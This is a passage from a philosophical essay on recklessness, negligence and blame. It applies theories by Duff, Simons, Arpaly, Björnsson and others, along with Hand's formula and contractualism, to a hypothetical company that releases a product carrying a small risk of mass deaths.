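However, a robber who leaves the risk out of his reasoning has not judged it worth taking, in any ordinary sense of those words. The victim's life does not matter to him, just as it does not matter to a robber who never noticed the risk. This is practical indifference, so Duff does better to return to his 1990 account than to insist that people can endorse what they have not noticed.

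Greenberg also doubts that there is a contrast between indifference, which Duff counts as reckless, and mere inattention, which he counts as negligent. Duff's account needs that contrast. The girl who burned the shed seems inattentive rather than indifferent, but Greenberg thinks she attracts sympathy because she lacked the capacity to see the danger and only property was at stake. If an agent could have paid attention and somebody's life depended on it, he thinks failing to do so is just as serious as being indifferent.

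This objection is less convincing. Lamond (2024), in *Culpability and Moral Vice*, discusses an anaesthetist called Adomako, who did not notice that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose, and the patient died as a result. Adomako admitted that he had panicked a little, and Lamond sees no sign that he lacked concern for the patient. Another anaesthetist might miss the same loose tube because he is doing a crossword. Both men could have noticed, and each was responsible for a patient's life, but the man with the crossword is surely worse because he is indifferent to his patient.

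Lamond identifies a practical difficulty for accounts of this kind. Even conscientious people have lapses, so it can be hard to show that a particular lapse came from caring too little. If we decide by what the agent is usually like, we are judging his character instead of what he did. Duff's question for the jury will settle cases as extreme as Miller's, but many ordinary lapses will remain unclear. This uncertainty gives courts a good reason to prefer a test of awareness, but it is less of a problem for moral critics, who can admit that they are unsure.

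### What awareness adds

Greenberg accepts that people can be to blame for risks they did not notice. He therefore cannot defend the standard account by saying that blame requires awareness, and has to explain why awareness makes risk-taking worse.

Greenberg answers that the aware agent had an extra opportunity to avoid the harm. He compares a man who breaks a window with a martial arts move, knowing that he might, with a woman who breaks a neighbour's window by felling a tree without noticing where it will land. The woman is to blame because she could have looked. But because she didn't look, she never knew of the danger and so could not stop because of it. The man knew, could have stopped for that reason, and carried on. Greenberg concedes that some readers may find this explanation underwhelming, but a modest explanation suits the modest claim that recklessness is worse than negligence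 when everything else is equal.

Greenberg presents his account as an improvement on those of two legal theorists, Findlay Stark and Andrew Simester. Stark argues that someone who chooses to risk a harm aligns himself with it in a special way. Simester says that a person who chooses to act for bad reasons aligns herself with those reasons, and so reveals what she values. Greenberg asks what this alignment is when someone takes a risk reluctantly and hopes no harm results. He thinks it consists in having had an opportunity to avoid the risk and not using it.

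Simester's theory is broader than those remarks suggest. As Lamond explains it, Simester holds that a wrongdoer is culpable when she engages badly with the reasons against her act, in a way that reflects a moral vice. She may know the relevant facts and choose to act on bad reasons, as reckless people do, or she may fail to notice the right reasons, as some negligent people do. Simester agrees with the standard account that recklessness involves a choice, and with Duff that a failure to notice can be a moral failing. Lamond objects to the word "vice", because a decent person can be culpable for a single lapse that is out of character.

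Some evidence suggests that ordinary people also think awareness matters. Simons describes an experiment in which Francis Shen and colleagues asked people to sort stories of wrongdoing into the categories of the *Model Penal Code* and to decide on punishments. The subjects reliably distinguished negligent acts from reckless ones, in which the agent is aware that harm might result, but could not reliably distinguish reckless acts from those in which the agent knows that it will. Simons suggests that people do not see why a higher perceived risk should by itself be decisive. If he is right, whether the agent knew of the danger matters more to them than how likely she thought the harm was.

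Greenberg's account explains why knowing is worse than not knowing, but not how much worse. Opportunities to respond also vary. A driver may have a second to respond to a danger, whereas a company may know about a flaw for months and discuss it at several meetings. It would be natural to blame the company more, and Simons argues that any plausible account based on choice must include how much opportunity the agent had to reflect.

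### Too little concern for others

The theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan accept that culpability is a matter of insufficient concern for others but insist that it requires awareness of the risk. According to Ingram's *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, they argue that culpability requires control, and that a driver who does not know her tyre is faulty controls her decision to drive but not the risk from the tyre. They conclude that negligent people are not culpable at all, so the law should not punish them.

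Most people would find that hard to accept. Theorists can make it easier to accept by tracing a lapse back to an earlier choice. Ingram gives the example of a climber who notices a weak rope but leaves it in her bag. A week later she has forgotten about it, and the rope snaps and kills her friend. She can be to blame for leaving it in the bag. But Ingram says that some negligent people made no such earlier choice.

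Ingram prefers the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's theory that people are blameworthy when their acts show that moral reasons do not move them enough. If you would rather see a film than go to a party for your friend's sister, and you tell your friend you are too busy, you have done wrong through a lack of good will, without wishing her any harm. This theory also offers Duff a way around Greenberg's argument, because it concerns a failure to respond to reasons. Although responding to a reason requires awareness of it, a person can fail to respond without being aware of it, and Miller certainly failed to respond.

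Simons complains that Alexander and Ferzan sometimes use "insufficient concern" as a label for every culpable state of mind. Used that way, the phrase cannot explain why those states are culpable. In *Retributivism Refined*, a review of their book, Simons also denies that recklessness can be the only measure of culpability and thinks they demand too much by requiring "conscious awareness" of the risk.

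His own term is culpable indifference, meaning a lack of proper concern for other people's rights and interests. It comes in degrees. An agent may give these rights and interests almost no weight, or only slightly less than she should. Indifference counts towards punishment only if it affects what she does, so a dangerous driver who hopes to hit someone, but drives no differently because of it, deserves no extra punishment for the hope.

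Simons develops the idea through a series of arson examples adapted from Claire Finkelstein. In one, an arsonist burns down her house for the insurance money while someone is asleep inside. She knows the sleeper has a 5% chance of dying and that he will have left if she waits an hour, but she does not wait. Another arsonist runs the same 5% risk for the same money, but has to act now because the fire will not work later. Both act wrongly and are aware of the risk, but the one who could have waited is more culpable because she put a stranger's life below an hour of her own time.

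Simons argues that culpable indifference depends on several things, including what the agent was trying to achieve, what alternatives she had, and what role she occupied. How little weight she gave to the victim's life is not enough to determine her culpability. Simons gives the example of a torturer who tries to keep his victim alive so that he can go on enjoying the torture. In a narrow sense he values his victim's life more than many killers value theirs, but that hardly makes him less culpable. This account is more complicated than the other theories, but it fits the cases better.

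### An organisation that admits the danger

Company A noticed the risk, so we can judge it without deciding whether Miller was reckless. On the standard account, the remaining question is whether the company's reasons were good enough, and its own opinion does not settle that. According to *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, Alexander and Ferzan think the word "substantial" adds nothing to "unjustifiable" in the legal definition of recklessness, whereas Duff would keep a word like it because some unjustified risks are too trivial for the criminal law. A 2% chance of killing 1,000 people is not trivial, so on either view the question is whether the risk was justified.

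Duff's later account is harder to apply. Company A endorses the risk, since it thinks the risk worth taking for the sake of its business. But it also believes the disaster will probably not happen, and hopes it will not. *Two Models of Criminal Fault* suggests that "advertent negligence" may be a better name than "recklessness" for this state of mind. Nearly every organisation that runs a small risk of catastrophe would then get the milder name, since hardly any would go ahead if they were sure of the deaths. That seems too generous, because when a harm is this large and this unlikely, a company can sincerely expect to avoid it and still give far too little weight to the people at risk.

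The example of the arsonists suggests a better way to judge the company. Company A might refuse to spend three more months on safety because a rival is about to release something more dangerous, or because it has already booked a hall for the launch. In both cases, it knows the same thing about the risk and has had the same opportunities to respond. If it was wrong to release in both cases, the company was reckless in both, but releasing for the sake of the booking is much worse.

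A company can wrongly release a technology without giving other people's interests too little weight. Lamond imagines someone who discloses state secrets in the mistaken belief that this will benefit others. Company A's directors might similarly believe, mistakenly, that an early release is best for the public. If they reached that view carefully, they resemble the careful manufacturer in Simons's earlier example. But they may have overrated their own interests without realising it, which Lamond counts as a way of being insufficiently moved by other people's interests. The record of the decision may help show which happened. If the board spent an hour on the rival's launch date and two minutes on the 1,000 people, that is evidence of practical indifference, and a better guide to the board's attitude than its spokesmen's statements about taking safety seriously.

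## Whether an agent who cares about those at risk can still be reckless

Greenberg, who defended awareness of risk as the mark of recklessness, describes a foreman at a building company who knows that some practices on the site endanger the workers' lives. He reluctantly lets them continue because the job has to finish on time. Suppose he also knows the workers by name, worries about them, and would be devastated if one of them fell. It sounds odd to call him indifferent, yet he seems clearly reckless.

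Executives who release products they fear often say that they lose sleep over the danger and wish they could wait. If recklessness is a kind of indifference, their concern might be a defence, depending on what they mean by caring.

### Three senses of caring

The foreman cares about the workers in the sense that he feels concern for them and wants them to be safe. He would drop the unsafe practices if he could still finish on time. But caring about people can also mean giving their safety the weight it deserves in one's decisions. If the deadline was not worth the danger, the foreman did not care in that sense.

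A person can feel concern without acting on it. Lamond discusses a parent who, in a fit of anger, refuses to help a disobedient child swimming in the sea, even though the child might drown. The parent probably has plenty of concern for the child, but it does not move them at that moment. A person can also give others their due without feeling much. Lamond thinks morality can require no more of Kant's cool-hearted man, who has no warmth towards other people but takes proper account of their interests. Similarly, Simons says the mostly unfeeling Mr Spock of *Star Trek* would not deserve extra punishment for his lack of feeling. In *Due Regard* (2022), Gunnar Björnsson rejects emotional caring as a test of good will because people can avoid blame without it. For example, a safety engineer who finds people tiresome but checks every bolt gives the workers all they can fairly demand of her.

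Strong feelings are not a reliable sign of what a person cares about most. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly observes that when she is thirsty, she may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends, though she cares about her friends far more. An executive may likewise be overcome one evening by the thought of the victims and still give them very little weight in decisions the next morning.

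Wanting people to be safe is easy to confuse with giving their safety due weight. Almost everyone wants strangers to be safe when it requires no sacrifice, so we learn little from that desire until we know what the person would give up for it. Company A can sincerely want 1,000 people to live and also want to launch before its rival, yet be wrong about which should take priority.

### The case that a caring agent cannot be reckless

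The philosophical argument for the executives' defence comes from theories on which blame responds to quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) points out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you will not resent the accident. Strawson thinks we demand some goodwill or regard from the people we deal with. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative" work by showing that the person met this demand even though he caused an injury.

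Arpaly has a similar theory, on which people are to blame when moral reasons do not move them enough. Björnsson gives a more exact version in *Explaining away epistemic skepticism about culpability*, on which an agent deserves moral blame for something bad if and only if it came about, in the normal way, because she cared less than we can properly demand of her. He applies this to recklessness too, saying that an act is a bad act of recklessness only insofar as it displays a substandard concern with certain risks.

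These views suggest a short argument.

1. A reckless act is a blameworthy one.
2. An act is blameworthy only if it expresses too little regard for others.
3. A person who cares about the people at risk does not have too little regard for them.

It follows that a person who cares about the people at risk is not reckless towards them.

The third premise is true if caring means giving people's safety its due weight. But executives who defend themselves by saying they care usually mean their feelings and hopes, and someone can have those and still give people's safety too little weight. Strawson's own paper does not support that defense. He says reluctance can make resentment inappropriate, but only if the agent had reasons that "acceptably override his reluctance". We therefore have to judge whether the agent's reasons, such as the foreman's deadline, were good enough.

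Björnsson's account gives the same result. In one of his examples, Vera is leaving a museum and knows that a vase may be just outside the door. She could look first or use another exit, but she does not want to take the time, so she opens the door, hoping the vase will survive. It breaks, and she is to blame despite her hope, because she cared too little about the risk to look first.

### How a caring agent can be reckless

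Regret does not make a product any safer. Simons argues that a killer can feel remorse even if he was extremely indifferent at the time of the killing. He cites a case in which a defendant fatally wounded someone in a game of Russian roulette and then felt remorse. A dissenting judge thought the remorse counted against a finding of extreme indifference, but the majority rejected that argument, and Simons agrees with the majority. A driver's idle hope of missing everyone should not reduce his punishment, since an idle hope of hitting someone would not increase it.

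Regret may even help the critic's case, because an executive who says he agonised over a danger has admitted he was aware of it.

Feelings do matter when we judge whether someone is callous. Simons observes that people are outraged by a criminal who calmly eats a sandwich after a serious crime, and he thinks they are right to blame the man for his callousness as well as for the crime. An executive who grieves avoids blame for that kind of callousness but is no less to blame for the release.

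Concern can also be real but too weak. Arpaly imagines Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside and she wants to finish the novel she is writing. Mary cares enough about her promise to feel guilty, and enough to avoid more serious breaches of trust, but not enough to make the trip. Arpaly thinks such people are much more common than people who care nothing for morality, though philosophers discuss them less. A company may likewise care enough to hire a safety team, and enough to cancel a product with a 30% chance of disaster, but not enough to accept a three-month delay.

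Arpaly suggests three rough signs of how much someone cares: what she feels, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her acting on her concern. Executives tend to cite their feelings as evidence that they care. The other two signs are better evidence about a company, because they can be seen in which dangers its staff look for and what it will give up to remove them.

Unlike Mary, Lamond's angry parent normally has strong concern, but it fails on one occasion. Björnsson can explain why such a lapse still deserves blame. An agent may meet the general demand that she care about others and still fall short of what we can demand in particular circumstances. He notes that staff rehearse for emergencies because it is natural to fall short in them. People also naturally fall short in the weeks before a rival's launch, and a company can usually anticipate those weeks.

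An executive may also care deeply about people without caring enough about the ones he endangers. Suppose Company A's product is a medical device. The staff have met some of the patients it would save, but nobody knows who the 1,000 people it might kill would be. The benefits to patients may help to justify the release, but the staff's sincere and unselfish concern for those patients cannot make up for their giving too little weight to everyone else.

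In *Due Regard*, Björnsson proposes that morality includes what he calls balancing norms, which require us to give each person's interests a certain comparative weight over time. The less weight we have given someone's interests so far, the more important it becomes to give them more. If he is right, a company that has already put bystanders at risk for the sake of its patients has a stronger reason to put those bystanders first next time.

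Concern for the beneficiaries can also be less pure than it looks. Arpaly recalls that Flaubert's Madame Bovary takes up charity after a love affair ends and loses interest when she finds another lover. She seems to love the romance of morality more than morality itself. A founder who dreams of curing a disease could ask himself how he would feel if a rival cured it first with an equally safe product. If he would be upset for months, the patients are probably not his main concern.

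### Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, a person steers her thinking towards a conclusion she wants, often without realising it. This can affect her view of what she is entitled to do. In another version of Björnsson's museum story, Vera knows that the vase may be there but thinks she is entitled to risk it, because a museum that puts fragile objects behind doors should bear the consequences. Björnsson calls this view self-serving and still blames her, because he thinks she reached it by caring too little about what her actions might do.

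It can also affect her estimate of the danger. Suppose Company A's analysts are honest, but their method is so rough that each analysis is equally likely to put the risk at 0.5%, 2% or 3.5%. The chief executive accepts a result of 0.5% straight away but orders a fresh analysis whenever the result is higher, up to three in all. The chance that all three results are above 0.5% is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. So he has about a 70% chance of ending up with a report that says 0.5%, even though the average estimate is 2%.

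If he sincerely believes that report, the standard account seems to treat him leniently. He knowingly took a risk of 0.5%, and his failure to see the rest of the risk looks like negligence, so his bias would have reduced the charge against him.

Quality-of-will theories can avoid this result by asking why he got the risk wrong. In *Due Regard*, Björnsson describes a series of people who each fail to help someone in need. One knows she ought to help but doesn't care. Another has all the evidence she needs but cares too little to draw the conclusion. Björnsson thinks the sharp line comes much further down the series, between people who had signs that would have alerted anyone who cared and those who had none. The chief executive had two or three analyses on his desk, so he is on the blameworthy side.

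On the standard account, the chief executive can also be reckless because of what he did knowingly. Simons (2015), in *Reluctant Pluralist*, compares a driver who speeds with one who, on a dare, drives blindfolded for a hundred yards along an apparently deserted road. The speeding driver thinks she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, while the blindfolded driver thinks her chance is only 1 in a million. But the blindfolded driver also knows that the blindfold has cut her ability to perceive such a danger from 95% to zero. Simons finds it plausible to treat the two as roughly equally culpable. If the chief executive realised that he was checking only the bad news, his position was similar to the blindfolded driver's.

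Caring about the victims does not protect him from this kind of error and may make it more likely. A man horrified by the thought of killing 1,000 people has a strong motive to find the 0.5% report convincing, whereas a man who doesn't mind has no need to persuade himself that he won't kill them. For Björnsson, though, caring about something includes being disposed to pay attention to relevant information. In that sense, a chief executive who avoids the alarming reports because they upset him cares too little, even though he feels a great deal of concern. His distress is a good reason to let someone else make the estimate.

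### When an agent weighs everyone fairly and miscalculates

Some people give everyone's safety its due weight and still make a mistake. Björnsson imagines having to solve a mathematical puzzle quickly to disarm a bomb in a crowded building. You concentrate as hard as you can, but make a stupid mistake and the bomb goes off. You may deserve criticism for your mathematics, but not moral blame for the deaths, because no moral shortcoming of yours caused them. Simons similarly says that someone is not culpably indifferent if she is "trying to get it right" and fails only through lack of skill or judgement.

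How this applies to Company A depends on what it got wrong. Suppose an analyst misplaces a decimal point, so the board believes the risk is 0.2% when the evidence supports 2%. The board thinks it is risking 2 expected deaths when it is risking 20. If a 0.2% risk would have been justified, the board is not reckless, because it does not knowingly take the larger risk. It is negligent if a reasonable company would have caught the error, and blameless if even careful checking would have missed it. *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility* (2017) similarly notes that a person who thought a bad outcome was possible sometimes has an excuse because it seemed unlikely to her.

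Suppose that the board has the right figure and tries to weigh everyone's interests fairly, but wrongly concludes that a 2% risk is worth taking. On the standard account, this board is reckless, because its belief that the risk was worth taking is no defense. On the quality-of-will theories, however, it may not be blameworthy. Goodrich raises a similar issue with a woman called Anne, who has good motives but unwittingly does wrong by failing to save an infant. If culpability requires what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "reprehensible configuration" of desires, Anne is not culpable.

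It seems best to call the board reckless but blame it very little. It knowingly took an unjustified risk, but the definition of recklessness does not determine how much blame a reckless agent deserves. The first premise of the argument for the caring agent is therefore too simple. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the board would probably not count as reckless at all, because an honest misjudgement of a close question is not a gross deviation from proper conduct.

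Honest misjudgement is a limited defence. The person with the bomb had no time and no help, whereas Company A picked its own release date and could have asked outsiders to check its reasoning. With 1,000 lives at stake, not asking them is a sign of too little regard for the people at risk. A board that reads the figures correctly and weighs everyone's interests fairly is also unlikely to go wrong unless the question is close. If the release was plainly unjustified, the critic therefore has good reason to doubt that the board weighed those interests fairly.

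### When the agent shares the danger

AI developers who fear that their technology could kill everyone expect to die too if it does, unlike a factory owner who lives away from the pollution he causes. Because these developers share the risk, it may seem that they cannot be treating other people's lives as if they mattered little.

Duff took the danger to Faulkner, the sailor who burned his ship, as a sign that Faulkner had not thought of the risk. That inference fails for people who have publicly described the danger. Sharing the risk suggests instead that they sincerely think it worth taking. Their conduct would also be worse if they imposed the danger on others while avoiding it themselves.

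But a person who avoids a disaster because he would die in it is acting out of prudence rather than concern for others. Ingram contrasts a man who gives to Oxfam to relieve suffering with one who gives the same amount for a tax benefit. The money does as much good either way, but only the first man acts out of moral concern. We can similarly ask whether a developer would take as many precautions if the release could not harm him. If he would take fewer, some of his caution was only for himself.

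People who face the same danger can also stand to gain very different amounts. Suppose the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would kill everyone in a town of 1,000 people, including Company A's chief executive. He stands to make $50 million if the release goes well, while most of his neighbours stand to gain nothing. He is willing to take the gamble because the money is worth the risk to him, but we can't infer from this that the gamble is fair to them.

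An agent who shares the risk has agreed to it, and the others have not. A man may go over a waterfall in a barrel if he likes, but he may not take a stranger's child with him, even though he is in the barrel too. Some people also enjoy danger. Simons describes two drivers who dare each other to a drag race in a busy car park instead of an empty one because they value the excitement of endangering others. The danger to the drivers themselves does not make them less reckless.

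If a developer thinks his rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway, the fact that he shares the danger is even weaker evidence that he cares about the others at risk. He expects much the same danger whether or not he releases the technology, so he gives up little of his own safety by releasing it.

### Three versions of Company A

Suppose three versions of Company A each know that the risk is 2% and release on the same day, but for different reasons. Assume for now that the release is unjustified.

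The silent company approves the release without discussing the people who might die. The directors of the grieving company talk about them constantly and sleep badly, but they would release whether the estimated risk was 2%, 20% or 50%. The third company would stop if the estimate rose above 3%.

| | Silent company | Grieving company | Company with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless |
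| Duff's practical indifference | Probably reckless | Reckless | Reckless only if it gave the victims far too little weight |
| Arpaly | Depends on what it would have done if it had thought about the victims | Most blame | Least blame |
| Björnsson | Same blame for the release | Same blame for the release | Same blame for the release |
| Simons | No mitigation | No mitigation for grief | Some mitigation if the limit affected what it did |

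The standard account treats the three companies alike because each knowingly took the same unjustified risk. Duff's test separates them by how much weight each gave the victims in practice. The grieving company gave them none, since no figure would have changed its decision. The silent company probably gave them none either, but its silence doesn't prove this. Like Duff's driver at the bend, a board can take account of something without mentioning it, and it may have decided long ago what level of risk it would accept. That explanation is believable for a routine product, but much less so for a new one that could kill 1,000 people.

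On Arpaly's theory, the grieving directors can be more to blame than the silent ones, even though they thought about the victims every day. Ingram uses one of Arpaly's examples to show why. John absent-mindedly pockets your pen while discussing the stock market, but would not have taken it if he had been paying attention. His friend Tim takes a pen just as absent-mindedly, but would have taken it anyway. Tim is more to blame because his act shows a greater lack of moral concern. If the silent directors are like John, and would have stopped if anyone had made them think about the victims, they are less to blame than the grieving directors, who would have gone ahead regardless. If they are like Tim, they are no better than the grieving directors.

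Björnsson disagrees. On his account, the amount of blame depends on how bad the result is and how large a shortcoming is needed to explain it. Any shortcoming beyond that adds no blame. Similarly, he holds that two students who solve the same mathematical problem deserve the same credit for it, even if one is much more able. Releasing at 2% takes a certain lack of concern. The grieving company's lack of concern is far greater, but the excess is not needed to explain the release, so the company deserves no more blame for the release than the other two.

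Björnsson's answer seems right about the release itself. All three companies exposed the same people to the same danger without a good enough reason. But a critic can separately blame the grieving company for being ready to release at any risk. That fault matters more than the release does to anyone deciding whether to trust the company with its next product, which might carry a risk of 20%.

The company deserves only some credit for setting the limit. Simons counts an attempt to avoid or reduce the risk as mitigation, so the limit counts in the company's favor if it led the company to keep measuring the risk, or to fix a flaw that would have pushed the estimate above 3%. If the board chose the limit after seeing the 2% estimate, and would have raised it had the estimate been 4%, the limit did not constrain the company. Even a genuine limit shows only that the company gave the victims some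 weight. If a 2% risk was already too much, the company set the limit too high.

### Whether an organisation can care

For convenience, the discussion so far has treated companies as if they could care. A company has no feelings, so it cannot feel concern. Its directors can, but their grief is their own, not the company's, as the second version of Company A shows. A company can want people to be safe only if it can have attitudes of its own, which philosophers dispute.

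An organisation can more plausibly care in the sense of giving people's safety due weight, because this does not require feelings. Björnsson defines caring about something as being disposed to pay particular attention to information relevant to it and to let that information guide one's behaviour. He is writing about individuals, but an organisation can meet much of this definition. Its staff can look for dangers and report them to the people who decide, and those people can change the decision in response. A sceptic might reply that such a company only has policies that give weight to people. But if giving people due weight is the kind of caring that matters for blame, any further caring the company lacks would not have cleared it of blame.

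The definition may seem too generous, because a lorry with a speed limiter detects its own speed and slows down, yet nobody thinks it cares about pedestrians. Björnsson can answer this, because he says that any account of responsibility should consider an agent's ability to grasp moral reasons. A company can grasp moral reasons through its people. If someone points out that its safety policy ignores the factory's neighbours, the board can understand the complaint and change the policy. A company that cannot hear such complaints, or never acts on them, is more like the lorry.

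The sceptic might also say that a company protects people only because accidents are expensive. Arpaly discusses Kant's prudent grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but earns no moral credit. A company that makes safe products to avoid lawsuits is in the same position, and for ordinary accidents its customers may not mind. The motive matters more with catastrophes. An accident that does $1 billion of damage can ruin a company worth $1 billion, and one that does $100 billion of damage can do no more than ruin it. A company that cares only about its own losses therefore has no reason to take more care over the larger disaster. It would need a policy of counting the extra victims for their own sake.

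An organisation can also fall short even though everyone in it cares. Every engineer at Company A might want to delay the release but assume that the others do not, so nobody speaks up. Björnsson makes a related point about fathers in the 1950s who paid for their sons' education but not their daughters'. One father might have found it hard to care equally about his daughters, because everyone he respected took the difference for granted. The fathers as a group could have done it quite easily, since each would have had the others' support. Similarly, a whole department could insist on a delay fairly easily, even though a single engineer may find it very hard.

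## Weighing the danger against the benefits

A company that gives strangers' safety its full weight may still put them at risk if its reasons are good enough, as bus companies and vaccine makers do every day. It helps to ask first whether Company A's release would be justified if it had no rivals. If so, the company doesn't need to mention competition. Otherwise, it has to argue that competition provides the missing justification, which is a separate claim with its own weaknesses.

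### Learned Hand's formula

The usual starting point is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was at fault for not taking the precaution if B was less than P times L.

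For Company A, the precaution is three more months of work. Releasing now carries a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 20 expected deaths. Waiting cuts the chance to 0.5%, or 5 expected deaths, so it prevents 15 expected deaths. The burden of waiting is 6 deaths, because the product would have saved 2 people a month. Six is less than 15, so releasing now fails the test. It would pass only if the product saved more than 5 people a month.

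A spokesman might reply that the product will save far more people than it is likely to kill, and he is right if it stays in use for the next five years.

| | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Release after three months | 114 | 5 | 109 |

But he has compared releasing now only with never releasing, and the company can also wait. Simons discusses a fuller version of Hand's test, proposed by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, that compares every available level of precaution. This version also shows when the company should stop waiting. If another three months would cut the risk only from 0.5% to 0.4%, the delay would prevent 1 expected death but lead to 6 deaths, so the company should release.

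Delay also costs money, and weighing that cost against lives requires a dollar value for each death prevented. The US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million when Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, described its method, which derives the figure from wages. If workers get an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for the one death they can expect. Waiting saves 9 more lives than releasing now, worth about $82 million at that rate, so the comparison would favour releasing now only if the delay cost more than that. Most of Company A's lost sales wouldn't count towards the cost, because without a rival many customers would buy three months later.

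### Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

The workers in that calculation took the risk themselves and got paid for it. The 1,000 people whom Company A might kill did neither. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, can treat the two groups alike. Simons notes that judges who discuss Hand's formula leave it unclear whether they mean it in that spirit or as a looser balancing that leaves room for rights. (They seldom give it to juries at all.)

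Perhaps everyone has a right not to be put at risk of death, but if that right were absolute, it would be wrong for anyone to drive. Simons imagines someone who drives very carefully to a shop two blocks away instead of walking. The driver adds a minuscule risk to other people's lives for a trivial convenience, and hardly anyone thinks she has violated their rights.

If people instead have a right only against being harmed, that right could cover either certain harm or actual harm. A right against certain harm would protect them from almost nothing, since even a gun pointed at someone's head might misfire. A right against actual harm would protect them from more, but it would not help Company A's board decide what to do, because the company could not know whether it had violated the right until the disaster had or hadn't happened.

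A threshold looks more promising. People might have a right not to be exposed to any risk of death above, say, 1 in 10,000. But a hundred companies could each expose the same town to a risk just below the threshold, and together give everyone in it a nearly 1 in 100 chance of dying.

It seems best to say that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that good enough reasons can override it. Driving to the shops is a weak reason to endanger others, but it can be good enough because the risk is tiny and the people endangered drive to the shops too. We still need a way to decide which reasons are good enough without simply adding up the expected harms and benefits again.

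### Justifying the risk to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues for contractualism, the theory that an act is right if the agent could justify it to everyone affected on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Under the standard form of the theory, we compare individuals' complaints one at a time and don't add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

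Risk is a problem for this theory because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the outcome is known. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen describes a choice between comparing people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) and comparing what happens to them (*ex post*).

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) defends a version of the *ex ante* test. To apply it to Company A, suppose the 1,000 people at risk are the residents of one town, and a million patients elsewhere could benefit. Releasing now instead of waiting raises each resident's chance of dying by 1.5 percentage points, or 15,000 in a million, and raises each patient's chance of surviving by 6 in a million. Each resident's complaint against releasing now is therefore 2,500 times as strong as any patient's complaint against waiting, so the company should wait.

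Here the *ex ante* test agrees with Hand's formula, but the two would disagree if the product were more useful. If it would save 200 patients during the delay instead of 6, Hand's formula would favour releasing now, because 200 lives is far more than 15. Yet releasing now would raise each patient's chance of survival by only 200 in a million, while lowering each resident's by 15,000 in a million. The residents would still have the stronger complaint, so the *ex ante* test would require the company to wait, even though 185 more people would die as a result.

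It is hard to accept that those 185 lives make no difference, but also hard to tell a resident that she must run a substantial risk of death so that a million strangers can each be very slightly safer. A reader who feels both worries could take the residents' complaint as a reason to demand much more than a bare net gain in lives saved, but not as a reason to rule out imposing the risk altogether.

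The disagreement disappears if the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. Suppose the disaster would kill 1,000 of the million patients at random. Releasing now would then raise each patient's chance of dying in the disaster by 15 in a million and lower their chance of dying from the disease by 6 in a million. Waiting therefore gives every patient a better chance of survival, and it also lowers the expected number of deaths. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises this as a problem for contractualists, since a fully *ex ante* test may recommend much the same as cost-benefit analysis.

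The *ex post* test, by contrast, seems to forbid too much. Eventually an aeroplane will crash into a house and kill someone inside. That person's complaint is much stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train, so it appears that nobody may fly. Scanlon originally replied that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, but does affect how much care the agent has to take. On this view, people may fly as long as airlines take proper precautions. Company A could not use this defence, because it has skipped a precaution it could take, three months' work that would remove three-quarters of the danger.

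Suikkanen objects that the *ex ante* test gives too much importance to information about who will be hurt. In the version where the product would save 200 of the million patients during the delay, suppose that the disaster would kill only the 1,000 patients who carry a rare gene. While nobody knows who they are, an early release gives each patient a 200 in a million chance of being saved and a 15 in a million chance of being killed, so the company may release. If the company runs a cheap blood test, it finds 1,000 people who each have a 15,000 in a million chance of being killed, and it must wait. The company would then have a reason not to run the blood test, which can't be right.

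The *ex ante* test also doesn't easily explain why the victims of a fair gamble should be compensated, according to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. If the gamble was acceptable to each person at the start, those who lose seem to have no complaint. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That is probably closer to what most of us think, though it doesn't give a numerical answer.

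### Consent and a share of the benefits

Consent can justify imposing a risk that would otherwise be wrong to impose. A surgeon may perform an operation that carries a one-in-fifty chance of death if the patient knows the odds and accepts them. A customer who clicks "I agree" without hearing about the danger has not given this kind of consent, so the company cannot use that agreement to justify the risk.

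An economic argument also supports letting customers decide. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, observes that people will pay only so much more for a safer car, so well-informed buyers lead manufacturers to about the right level of safety. He adds that the market doesn't price some risks, such as environmental hazards. The residents of Company A's town are not its customers, so they can't refuse the product, choose a safer one, or get a lower price in return for the risk of living nearby.

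Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, because one stubborn person could then block a vaccine. Some philosophers instead ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable. That can be a useful check, but a company that answers the question itself has not obtained anyone's permission.

Sharing the benefits can sometimes partly substitute for consent. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them also benefit from being able to drive, so each can regard the risk as something she accepts in exchange for that freedom. Company A could make a similar argument if its town were full of its patients, but not if the residents bear the danger while patients and shareholders elsewhere get the benefits. Paying the residents or giving them free treatment would make the arrangement fairer, but would not show that they had agreed to it.

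With the original figures, releasing now is hard to defend on any of these grounds. Waiting saves more lives, the residents have the stronger complaint, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

### When the loss is enormous and the odds are uncertain

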